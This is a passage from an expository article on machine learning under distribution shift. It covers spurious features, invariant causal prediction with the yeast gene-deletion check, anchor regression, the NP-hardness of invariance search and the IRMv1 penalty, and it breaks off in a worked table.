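# Invariance and stability under distribution shift: invariant risk minimisation, stable learning and novelty detection

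## Distribution shift, environments and spurious features

Supervised machine learning builds a predictor from examples that pair inputs, such as photographs, with labels, such as the names of the animals in them. The standard theory assumes that the inputs a system receives in use come from the same probability distribution as the training examples. This assumption often fails, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a wildlife camera is moved to another valley. Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and labels in training and in use. It can make a predictor inaccurate even if the predictor scored well on new data from the original source. Invariance methods look for relationships that stay the same across several sources of training data. Stability methods reweight a single dataset so that the predictor relies less on unreliable features.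 Both aim to keep predictions accurate after a shift, whereas novelty detection aims to identify inputs that contain something new.

### Cows, camels and grass

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example, in which a neural network learns to classify photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so the network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. This rule fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

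That thought experiment has a real precedent. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through a commercial labelling service. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with confidence 0.99. For cows on a beach, the top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal.

They used images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. They trained a network on 13,553 images from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it at those locations and at nine new ones in the same region. The error rate was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones, although the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double. Background scenery is therefore probably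 not the only cause. Lighting, camera type and camera angle also differ between locations.

It is hard to establish whether current models still make the cow mistake. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that models which answer questions about images may still rely on backgrounds when evidence for the object is missing or ambiguous. But a drop in accuracy on unusual pictures does not prove this, because differences in viewpoint, scale and pose can also make a picture hard. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) examines CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, on a benchmark that sorts animal photographs into an easy set and a hard set. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set, yet the proportion attributable to the background was about 6% in both.

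### Risk, environments and features

An environment is a source or condition of data collection with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels: one hospital, one country, one year. Write $X^e$ and $Y^e$ for the input and label in environment $e$, and let the loss $\ell$ measure how far a prediction falls from the true label. The risk of a predictor $f$ in that environment is its expected loss there:

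$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)]$$

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the training examples and minimises their average loss. In *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis that extends the work on invariance, Arjovsky (2019) notes that ERM was not designed for shifted data. Its one guarantee under shift is that it is essentially the best available method when future environments are random draws from the same pool as the training environments, average performance is what matters, and nothing else is known about the problem.

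The invariance literature mostly aims at something harsher, the worst risk over every environment that might arise:

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f)$$

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation means predicting known labels correctly on data from a shifted distribution. The set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains the training environments and many that nobody has observed. Arjovsky acknowledges that when predictors are judged by their maximum risk over this set, one very noisy environment can dominate the maximum and hide differences between predictors in all the other environments.

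Most modern predictors have two parts: a representation that turns the raw input into features, and a final classifier that turns the features into a prediction. A feature is invariant if its relation to the label is the same in every environment considered, and spurious if that relation changes. Spurious features can still be informative. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cow pictures from one country show pasture, as do 90% of those from another. Green predicts cows very well in both countries, but it is spurious because the ‌strength of the relation differs between them. A learner can detect this difference only if the two collections are kept separate. Common practice is to mix the data instead. The original NIST handwriting data came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of the popular MNIST version shuffled it so that the training and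 test sets held similar mixes of writers. Shuffling removed the information about what stays stable from one writer to the next.

However, a predictor can be invariant but useless. For example, one that ignores its input relies on nothing that could change. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) therefore seeks the most accurate invariant predictor.

### Which part of the distribution moves

A joint distribution factors into the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, and the distribution of the label given the input, $P(Y|X)$. In covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y|X)$ does not. The survey *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) calls a change in $P(Y|X)$ "concept shift".

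The cow on the beach is an example of covariate shift. The correct label for a given image stays the same, but beaches become more common. The relation between the label and one feature, the greenness of the landscape, does change. Arjovsky points out that with unlimited data, even from a single sufficiently varied environment, ERM would learn to rely on the cow's shape, because shape matches the label perfectly and grass matches it only about nine times in ten. On this account, networks learn the shortcut because data are limited and because, when a network has more parameters than examples, training tends to find the simplest pattern that fits. Under concept shift, more data from the same environments does not help, because the best rule for those environments is wrong elsewhere.

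How often each kind of shift occurs depends on the field. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes most shifts in computer vision to changes in the inputs, since people label images consistently, whereas in tabular data about people or places the relation between inputs and label often changes because important variables are missing. Arjovsky and colleagues make a similar distinction within medicine and vision. When a person labels a picture by looking at it, the picture causes the label, so the relation between them should be fairly stable. An X-ray does not cause the result of a biopsy, so if that result is the label, the relation may well vary.

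Separating covariate shift from concept shift also requires some overlap between the datasets' inputs. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the existing measure of concept shift is ill-defined when the training and test inputs cover different regions. If one dataset has no inputs of a given kind, we cannot compare how those inputs relate to labels in the two datasets.

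### Structural equations and interventions

Researchers use causal theory to say which relations should persist when the distribution shifts. A structural equation model gives each variable an equation that computes it from its direct causes and an independent noise term. The joint distribution is then a product of factors, where each factor is the distribution of one variable given its direct causes. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and so creates a new environment. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) states the principle that intervening on some variables leaves the factors of all the others unchanged.

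*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) supports this claim with the idea of a mechanism of nature that "does not care what we feed into it". Its example is the splicing of genetic sequences. Genomes differ between species, but the basic splicing machinery is plausibly stable through evolution, so a model that captured the machinery might carry over from one species to another. A mere correlation gives no such reason to expect stability. The number of storks may predict the human birth rate quite well, but the predictor's training data would not show what happens if a government breeds storks to raise the birth rate.

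The causal direction of the prediction also matters. In handwriting, the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image, so a classifier that recovers the digit from the image infers a cause from its effect. The probability that an ambiguous scrawl is a 7 changes with how common 7s are.

All this is an assumption about the world, and it may be wrong. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) states a related hypothesis, that small changes in distribution usually affect only a few mechanisms at once. Nothing protects a predictor if the change affects the equation that produces the label. Arjovsky and colleagues exclude such cases by definition. They allow only interventions that leave the average label, given its direct causes, unchanged, though the noise around that average may vary within a finite range.

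### A regression with three variables

Arjovsky and colleagues give a small example in which one can calculate everything. Let $s$ be a variance that differs between environments, and generate the data in this order:

- $X_1$ is random with mean zero and variance $s$.
- $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance $s$.
- $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1.

The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$ by least squares. $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$. The two training environments have $s = 10$ and $s = 20$.

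Regression on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. Regression on both variables gives $1/(s+1)$ for $X_1$ and $s/(s+1)$ for $X_2$, or (0.09, 0.91) in the first environment and (0.05, 0.95) in the second. Least squares puts nearly all the weight on $X_2$ because $X_2$ differs from the label by noise of variance 1, compared with 10 or 20 for $X_1$. ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments gives about (0.06, 0.94).

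The pooled rule's two weights add up to 1, so $X_1$ cancels out of the error and only the two noise terms remain. Its mean squared error is $(s + 225)/256$. The invariant rule, which predicts $Y = X_1$, has a mean squared error of $s$.

| Environment | Best weights there ($X_1$, $X_2$) | Error of pooled rule | Error of invariant rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s = 10$ (training) | (0.09, 0.91) | 0.92 | 10 |
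| $s = 20$ (training) | (0.05, 0.95) | 0.96 | 20 |
| $s = 0.1$ | (0.91, 0.09) | 0.88 | 0.1 |
| $s = 10$, with $X_2$ fixed at one million | (1, 0) | about 880 billion | 10 |

In the training environments, the invariant rule's error is ten to twenty times larger than the pooled rule's. The invariant rule does better only when $s$ drops below about 0.88. In the last row, an intervention has replaced the link from $Y$ to $X_2$ with a constant, and the pooled rule's error grows without limit as that constant grows. The same happens to any rule with a nonzero weight on $X_2$, so $Y = X_1$ is the only linear rule whose worst-case risk stays finite. Whether it is the right rule depends on whether environments like those in the last two rows could occur. If $s$ will always lie between 10 and 20 and nobody intervenes on $X_2$, the pooled rule is much better.

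The invariance here is also limited, because the average of $Y$ given $X_1$ is the same in every environment but the scatter around it changes with $s$.

Unlike the cow problem, this one does not go away with more data, since the pooled weights above are already what infinite data would give. Training for the worst case among the training environments does not help either, because it would mean optimising for $s = 20$, which puts slightly more weight on $X_2$ than pooling does. Arjovsky and colleagues prove, under technical conditions, that such robust training amounts to minimising some weighted average of the training risks. It can therefore interpolate between the training environments, but the safe rule lies outside them. Another popular idea is to keep only features whose distribution looks the same in every environment, but this would throw out $X_1$, whose variance doubles from the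 first environment to the second. The features' relation to the label has to stay fixed, but their distribution can change.

### Two strategies

One strategy is to keep the environments separate and compare them. By comparing the data for $s = 10$ and $s = 20$, a learner can see that the regression on $X_1$ alone gives the same coefficient in both, while the coefficients in the other regressions change. This works only if the environments have different distributions. Every correlation looks stable across two random halves of one dataset, because both halves follow the same distribution.

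Often there is only one dataset, with no record of where each example came from. Liu and colleagues describe stable learning as the branch that treats shift as selection bias, where some combinations of features are too common in the sample. It reweights the examples until the input features are statistically independent, so that a cow's shape is no longer correlated with grass. This works only if the sample includes some cows that are not on grass.

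### Generalising and detecting

Both strategies assume that the right answer is one of the known labels. If the cow and camel classifier is shown a horse, it has no correct label to give, however well it ignores the scenery, and a warning would be more useful. Novelty detection is the task of flagging inputs whose content was absent from training. Many papers call it OOD detection, which is easily confused with OOD generalisation. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two by the kind of change researchers mostly use to test them, which is a change of style or domain for generalisation and new classes for detection. A detector should report changes in content, called content shifts, and ignore changes in background, style or equipment, called nuisance shifts.

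A detector in use meets both unfamiliar-looking examples of known classes and examples of new classes. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built a test around a system that recognises COVID-19 in chest X-rays from a single image bank. The detector should accept chest X-rays from other hospitals, although they look different, and reject X-rays of hand bones. On a similar test with handwritten and printed digits, a leading detector of the time accepted everything, including photographs of objects and scenes.

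A classifier can generalise well and still fail to detect unknown classes. If the cow and camel classifier relied on a perfectly invariant feature, the hump, it would label a horse a cow with high confidence, because a horse has no hump. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, that training on known classes does not encourage a network to learn the features that would distinguish an unknown class. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tried to detect dogs by measuring how far their features were from those of the training images. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the detector scored 0.537, because the network's features for dogs and cats largely overlapped.

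Whoever runs the system partly decides which features count as content and which count as nuisance. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, count ink marks on photographs of skin lesions as something a detector should report. The ink does not change the lesion or its diagnosis, but it makes the classifier less accurate.

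## Invariant causal prediction and the yeast gene deletions

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced invariant causal prediction, a method with a statistical guarantee that compares environments to look for the direct causes of a target variable $Y$ among a list of candidate variables. Interventions on other variables leave the distribution of $Y$ given its direct causes unchanged. The method therefore searches for sets of variables given which the distribution of $Y$ is the same in every environment, and treats each such set as a possible set of causes.

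### The procedure and its guarantee

The procedure has four steps:

1. List every subset of the candidate variables, including the empty one.
2. For each subset $S$, test whether $Y$ given $S$ behaves the same in all environments. In the linear version, one regression equation must hold everywhere, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of noise.
3. Discard the subsets that fail the test at a chosen level $\alpha$, such as 5%.
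4. Report the variables that all the remaining subsets have in common.

A quick form of the test fits one regression to the pooled data, then checks whether the residuals (the gaps between actual and predicted values) have the same mean and variance in each environment.

Let $S^*$ be the true set of direct causes and $\hat{S}$ the reported set. The guarantee is

$$P(\hat{S} \subseteq S^*) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

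With $\alpha$ at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every reported variable is a real cause. The set of real causes passes its test with probability at least $1-\alpha$. When it passes, it is one of the sets being intersected, so the intersection contains only real causes. This guarantee holds however many subsets the procedure tests, because accepting a wrong subset can remove variables from the intersection but never add any.

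### Two candidates by hand

Suppose there are two candidates, a cause of $Y$ and an effect of $Y$:

- $X_1$ is random with mean zero and variance $v$.
- $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance 1.
- $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1.

Environment A has $v = 1$ and environment B has $v = 4$. With unlimited data the test makes no mistakes, so we can calculate the outcome for all four subsets.

| Subset | Best weights in A | Residual variance in A | Best weights in B | Residual variance in B | Outcome |
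|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | none | 2 | none | 5 | fails |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | passes |
| $X_2$ | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 | fails |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | passes |

Two subsets pass, $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$, so the procedure reports their intersection, $X_1$, and leaves out $X_2$. The pair predicts $Y$ better than $X_1$ alone and is just as stable across A and B. But neither environment disturbed the link from $Y$ to $X_2$, so the data cannot show whether that link would hold in an environment that did.

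With $v = 1$ as before, consider two different environments: C, which raises $X_2$ by 1, and D, which lowers it by 1. $Y$ has the same distribution in both, so the empty subset passes. The intersection of the passing subsets is therefore empty, and the procedure returns no causal predictors.

### Why the answer is often empty

The answer is also empty whenever the environments leave the distribution of $Y$ unchanged, which is always the case when there is only one environment. It is empty too if two subsets with no variable in common both pass, which can happen when two candidates carry nearly the same information. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) remark in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that the answer easily collapses to the empty set when there are too few interventions.

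More varied environments help, since in principle a new environment can add to the set of causes that the data identify but never shrink it. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues prove that a separate intervention on every variable except $Y$ is enough to identify all the direct causes of $Y$. A single intervention can be enough if it acts on a cause of $Y$ that all the other causes affect. An intervention on an effect of $Y$ can only rule that effect out as a cause.

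The procedure can also come back empty because the model is wrong and every subset fails. It would do so on the three-variable regression in the previous section, where the noise in $Y$ itself changed between environments. The method needs the following assumptions:

- Nobody intervenes on $Y$, and its noise has the same distribution everywhere.
- In the main version, no hidden variable affects both $Y$ and its causes.
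- The standard tests also assume linear relations and Gaussian noise.

The user does not have to know which variables the environments changed, or how. If a hidden variable interferes, the method may select a variable that is not a direct cause. Peters and colleagues show that, under a further technical condition, any variable it selects would still be at least an indirect cause and not an effect.

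In simulations of 100 scenarios, the method kept its rate of false reports at or below the intended 5%, while the rates of competing methods reached 40% and more. It was the best at finding the complete set of causes in only 23 scenarios, while LiNGAM, a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise, was the best in 54.

Environments can also come from observational data. Peters and colleagues used records of 4,739 American school pupils to study what causes a pupil to earn a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils by whether they lived within ten miles of a four-year college. Such a split is valid if the splitting variable is not a consequence of $Y$, and here the distance came before the degree. Of the 8,192 possible subsets of predictors, 1,565 passed the invariance test. Only the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a college degree had a clear effect. This result is plausible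 but hard to verify.

### The yeast experiment

Yeast data allow a proper check of the method's causal claims. Biologists had measured the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. Deleting a gene is an intervention on it, so if the method identifies gene A as a cause of gene B, one can see whether B's activity changed in the strain without A.

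Peters and colleagues used two environments, the ordinary samples and the pooled deletion strains. To keep the check fair, they divided the deletion strains into three groups. To test whether gene A affects other genes, they used only the two groups that did not contain the strain without A. They also left out the strain without the target gene, because deleting that gene intervenes on $Y$.

Testing every subset of 6,170 genes is infeasible, so Peters and colleagues used a regression technique called boosting to pick ten candidates for each target, then tested subsets of up to three. They discarded targets for which no subset fitted reasonably well, and kept only results in which a single gene emerged as the cause. They set the thresholds so that, if the assumptions held, the chance of any false report in the whole dataset would be at most 1%.

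An effect counted as confirmed if, in the strain with the supposed cause deleted, the target gene's activity was in the top or bottom 1% of its ordinary range. About 9.2% of all gene pairs meet this criterion, so random guesses would be right about that often.

The method reported eight effects that could be checked against the held-out deletions, and six were confirmed. Random guessing would get more than four out of eight right less than once in a thousand attempts. Peters and colleagues also took the eight top-ranked pairs from each of four other methods, two based on causal graphs and two on plain correlations. None of the four had more than two pairs confirmed.

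Eight pairs is a small sample, and the success rate depends on the settings. With a looser requirement on model fit, nine of the 21 reported pairs were confirmed, and with a different technique for picking candidates, five of eight were. The success rate was above 9.2% in every variant.

The two failures are harder to dismiss, because even one was very unlikely under the assumptions. The check may be partly at fault, since it relies on a single measurement per deletion, and a deletion may also disturb other parts of the network. But in the third-ranked pair, the deletion did reduce the activity of the supposed cause, and the target stayed as active as usual. The experiment is good evidence that the method can pick out likely causes, but it does not support the 1% error rate, which probably doesn't hold because real gene networks have hidden variables and nonlinear relations.

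The method also misses nearly all the effects. There are about nine million pairs of a deleted gene and a possible target, and 9.2% of them, or roughly 800,000, are effects. The method reported eight. Many of the others must be indirect effects, which the method does not try to find. *Perturbation graphs, invariant causal prediction and causal relations in psychology* explains that, when experiments disturb one variable at a time, recording what else changes gives direct and indirect causes together, whereas invariant causal prediction gives the direct ones.

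### Anchor regression

As the three-variable regression showed, a rule that uses only the causes of $Y$ is safest under extreme interventions but gives up accuracy under mild shifts. In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) propose a compromise with one adjustable parameter.

The anchor $A$ is a variable from outside the system that shifts the variables in it, such as a label for the hospital or the experimental batch. For any weights $b$, the residual $Y - X^\top b$ splits into a part that $A$ predicts linearly, written $P_A(Y - X^\top b)$, and the rest. Anchor regression chooses the weights that minimise

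$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big((\mathrm{Id} - P_A)(Y - X^\top b)\big)^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A(Y - X^\top b)\big)^2\big]$$

where $\mathrm{Id}$ leaves the residual as it is. If $A$ is an environment label, the predictable part is just the average residual in each environment. The second term is then large for a rule that predicts too high in one hospital and too low in another.

At $\gamma = 1$ the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is ordinary least squares. As $\gamma$ grows, it approaches instrumental variables regression, a standard method from economics. This limit gives the causal weights if $A$ affects $Y$ only through the inputs. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also allow $A$ to affect $Y$ directly. The data then no longer determine the causal weights, but the guarantee against shifts still holds.

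In a linear model, anchor regression is guaranteed to choose the weights that minimise the worst-case squared error over all shifts up to a strength set by $\gamma$. With a single numerical anchor $A$, for example, the residual is some noise plus $cA$, where $c$ depends on the weights. The expected squared error is the variance of the noise plus $c^2\,\mathbb{E}[A^2]$, and anchor regression multiplies the last term by $\gamma$. The result equals the expected squared error if future shifts were $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times as large as the typical shift in training. Smaller shifts add less error, so this is the worst case up to that size. The guarantee does not cover shifts in directions that the anchor never produced in training.

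Environments C and D, where invariant causal prediction reported nothing, are a simple example. If they supply equal amounts of data, the best weight on $X_2$ is $1/(2+\gamma)$ and the remaining weight goes to $X_1$. The table gives the squared error when a future shift moves $X_2$ by 1, as in training, or by more.

| Rule | Weights ($X_1$, $X_2$) | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 3 | Shift of 10 |
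|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares ($\gamma = 1$) | (0.67, 0.33) | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 11.67 |
| Anchor regression ($\gamma = 4$) | (0.83, 0.17) | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 3.50 |
| Causal rule ($\gamma \to \infty$) | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With $\gamma = 4$ the rule is the best possible for shifts of up to 2. It still beats the causal rule at a shift of 3 but is clearly worse at 10. Choosing $\gamma$ therefore means guessing how large future shifts will be, since this can't be determined from the training data alone.

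Anchor regression with environment labels responds only to changes in averages. In environments A and B, every variable has an average of zero and only the variances differ, so the penalty is zero for any weights and $\gamma$ has no effect. Invariant causal prediction used that difference in variance to find the cause.

### The cost of searching for invariance

Invariant causal prediction may have to test every subset of the candidate variables, and each extra candidate doubles the number of subsets. Thirteen candidates have 8,192 subsets, while for 6,170 genes the number of subsets has more than 1,800 digits. Anchor regression avoids this search, but it assumes that environments shift the variables of a linear system and change nothing else. We might hope for an algorithm that finds invariant subsets quickly without that assumption.

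Gu and colleagues proved in January 2025 that the general problem is NP-hard. If some algorithm could solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, then every problem whose solutions are quick to check could also be solved in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that this is impossible (the conjecture P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

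They consider two environments in which we know exactly how the variables are correlated with one another and with $Y$. They ask whether some non-empty subset of the variables has the same best linear weights for predicting $Y$ in both environments, with the weights not all zero.

The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3SAT into this question. Each clause of the puzzle lists three conditions on true-or-false variables, and at least one of the three must hold. The task is to decide whether any assignment of the variables satisfies every clause. A clause can be satisfied in seven ways. Gu and colleagues create a regression variable for each way and add one extra variable for the whole puzzle, so a puzzle with $k$ clauses becomes a regression with $7k+1$ variables. They choose the first environment so that the weights in any invariant solution must be 0 or 1, and they encode contradictions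 between choices in the correlations of the second environment. An invariant subset therefore corresponds to choosing one way of satisfying each clause without contradictions, and it exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. This means that a fast method for finding invariant subsets would also solve 3SAT fast.

If P ≠ NP, this rules out any polynomial-time algorithm that works on every linear problem, even with only two environments. More data would not help, because the problem already assumes perfect knowledge of the correlations. Accepting an approximate answer does not help in general either. This is worse than in ordinary variable selection, where finding the best small set of predictors is also NP-hard but fast methods still give decent predictions. The problem remains hard if most variables are uncorrelated with one another, and also under the stricter condition of Peters and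 colleagues that the noise must match. By a randomised version of the argument, it remains hard even if there is at most one non-trivial solution.

But NP-hardness concerns the worst case. A computer can search thirteen variables exhaustively in little time. Real problems may have a structure that makes them easier than problems built to encode logic puzzles, and a heuristic may work well in practice without any guarantee.

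### A penalty for unstable variables

Gu and colleagues use this opening to build an estimator of their own. It minimises the average squared error over the environments plus a penalty on each variable's weight $\beta_j$:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \mathbb{E}\big[(Y^e - \beta^\top X^e)^2\big] + \gamma \sum_j w_k(j)\,|\beta_j|$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of training environments, and $w_k(j)$ measures how unstable variable $j$ is. To calculate it, one takes every subset of at most $k$ variables that includes $j$, measures how much the best linear prediction from that subset differs between environments, and keeps the smallest result. A variable is not penalised if it belongs to at least one perfectly stable subset of this size. Limiting the subsets to $k$ variables also limits the computation.

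At $\gamma = 0$ the solution is pooled least squares, the most predictive rule for the training data. As $\gamma$ grows, the weights on unstable variables shrink continuously towards zero. For large enough $\gamma$ the solution is the causal one if every true cause belongs to a stable subset of at most $k$ variables and the environments disturb all the misleading variables. The second condition fails in environments A and B above. The pair $X_1$ and $X_2$ is stable there, so with $k = 2$ neither variable is penalised and $X_2$ keeps its weight whatever the value of $\gamma$.

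Gu and colleagues illustrate the path with one cause, $X_1$, and two effects, $X_2$ and $X_3$. In the first environment, $Y$ influences both effects with strength 2/3. In the second, the strength is 1/2 for $X_2$ and 1/4 for $X_3$. The penalty is zero for $X_1$ and larger for $X_3$ than for $X_2$, because $X_3$'s relation to $Y$ changed more. At moderate values of $\gamma$, the rule still uses the effects, and it predicts better than either endpoint of the path in a new environment where $Y$'s influence on them has weakened only a little.

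They also tested the estimator on daily returns of 100 large American stocks. The task was to predict the return of one property company from the other stocks' returns on the same day and all the stocks' returns on the day before. They trained on two periods of 100 days, tuned the settings on the next 200 days, and scored each method by its worst $R^2$ over four later periods. An $R^2$ of 1 is perfect, and anything below 0 is worse than always predicting the average. The new estimator scored 0.13 for one company and 0.05 for another. Anchor regression scored −0.20 and −0.02. Only one of the four rival methods scored above zero, and only for one of the companies.

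The estimator's advantage was smaller on climate data. After training on 1950 and 2000, it predicted four quantities for 2020, including air temperature and sea-level pressure. On all four, its error was about 3% lower than that of anchor regression, the next best method, but this gap was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

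## Invariant risk minimisation and the coloured digits

Invariant causal prediction and anchor regression both need a list of meaningful variables, such as the activity of each gene or the return on each stock. A photograph supplies only pixels, and no single pixel explains the label "cow". Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causal relationships hold between the real-world things a camera captures, so a method for images has to learn features from the pixels and work out which of them are stable. They designed IRM to do both through gradient-based training, without searching through subsets of variables. They also wanted it to tolerate changes in the noise around the label. Such changes made invariant causal prediction reject every subset in the three-variable regression.

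### The objective

Let $\Phi$ be the representation, $w$ the classifier on top of it, and $w \circ \Phi$ the predictor that applies one after the other. IRM solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training environments. The constraint allows only representations for which one classifier is the best possible in every training environment. Among these, the minimisation picks the one with the lowest total risk, which excludes representations that are stable only because they ignore the input. The problem has two levels, because checking a single candidate $\Phi$ already means finding the best classifier in each environment.

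With squared error, the best prediction for a feature value $h$ is the average label of the inputs that have this value. The constraint therefore amounts to

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for every pair of training environments and every $h$ that occurs in both. The same holds for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, where the average of a 0-or-1 label is the probability of a 1. The condition says nothing about feature values that occur in only one environment, so it is weak when the environments barely overlap.

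Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, gives an equivalent condition for cross-entropy and unrestricted classifiers:

$$Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X)$$

Here $E$ is the environment an example came from. The condition means that once we know the features, the environment gives no further information about the label. For regression, this is stricter than IRM. In the three-variable example, IRM with squared error accepts $X_1$, but $Y$ is not independent of the environment given $X_1$, because the spread of $Y$ given $X_1$ grows with $s$.

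### From a constraint to a penalty

Enforcing the constraint exactly would mean finding each environment's best classifier again whenever the representation changed. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, that measures how far $w$ is from being the best classifier in each environment. Most of their derivation concerns how to measure this.

With squared error, the best linear classifier for a given representation has a formula:

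$$w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top]^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)Y^e]$$

The squared distance between $w$ and $w^e_\Phi$, the obvious penalty, can jump from zero to a huge value when the representation barely changes. In the three-variable regression, take the representation $(X_1, cX_2)$, where $c$ scales $X_2$, and the classifier $(1, 0)$, which ignores the second feature. At $c = 0$ the representation keeps only the cause, $X_1$, and the distance is zero. At a tiny nonzero $c$, the best classifier multiplies the second feature by a huge number to undo the scaling, so the distance is huge.

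The remedy is to multiply through by the matrix that the formula inverts. The penalty becomes

$$\big\| \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top]\, w - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)Y^e] \big\|^2$$

This penalty is also zero exactly when $w$ is optimal, but it changes smoothly with the representation. In the example it equals $c^2s^2$. The table compares the two penalties in the environment with $s = 10$.

| $c$ | Squared distance between classifiers | Smooth penalty |
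|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Starting from $c = 1$, gradient descent would move away from the right answer if it minimised the distance, and towards it if it minimised the smooth penalty.

Training can shrink the smooth penalty without changing the predictions. For example, halving every feature and doubling the classifier's weights cuts the penalty to a quarter. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing $w$ in advance and training only $\Phi$. This doesn't limit which predictors the model can learn, since rescaling $\Phi$ has the same effect on the predictions as rescaling $w$.

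The fixed classifier can even be the single number 1. For linear rules, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a weight vector $v$ is an invariant predictor for some linear representation exactly when

$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0$$

in every environment. This means that no environment's risk would fall if we multiplied all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1. To test a rule, then, it is enough to scale its output.

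The same test works with any network as long as the loss is convex and differentiable, as squared error and cross-entropy are. It gives the practical method, IRMv1:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole network, including its last layer. The program multiplies the network's output by a dummy number $w = 1$, computes the gradient of each environment's risk with respect to $w$, and penalises the square of that gradient. With $\lambda = 0$ this is ERM. When training uses small random batches, Arjovsky and colleagues multiply the gradients from two separate batches instead of squaring one, because the square of a noisy estimate is too large on average. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies this penalty to text classifiers.

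Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that every truly invariant predictor passes the scalar test, and that allowing a linear classifier with many weights would not make the test stricter. Some predictors that are not invariant also pass, a possibility that Arjovsky and colleagues had raised and left open. Several later counterexamples use such predictors.

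### The penalty on the three-variable regression

For a rule with weights $v$, the gradient in IRMv1 is $2\,\mathbb{E}[(v^\top X - Y)\, v^\top X]$. The table lists its value for three rules, along with each rule's total risk over the two training environments.

| Rule | Weights ($X_1$, $X_2$) | Gradient at $s = 10$ | Gradient at $s = 20$ | Sum of squared gradients | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
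| Pooled | (0.06, 0.94) | +0.59 | −0.59 | 0.69 | 1.9 |
| Invariant | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Always predict zero | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

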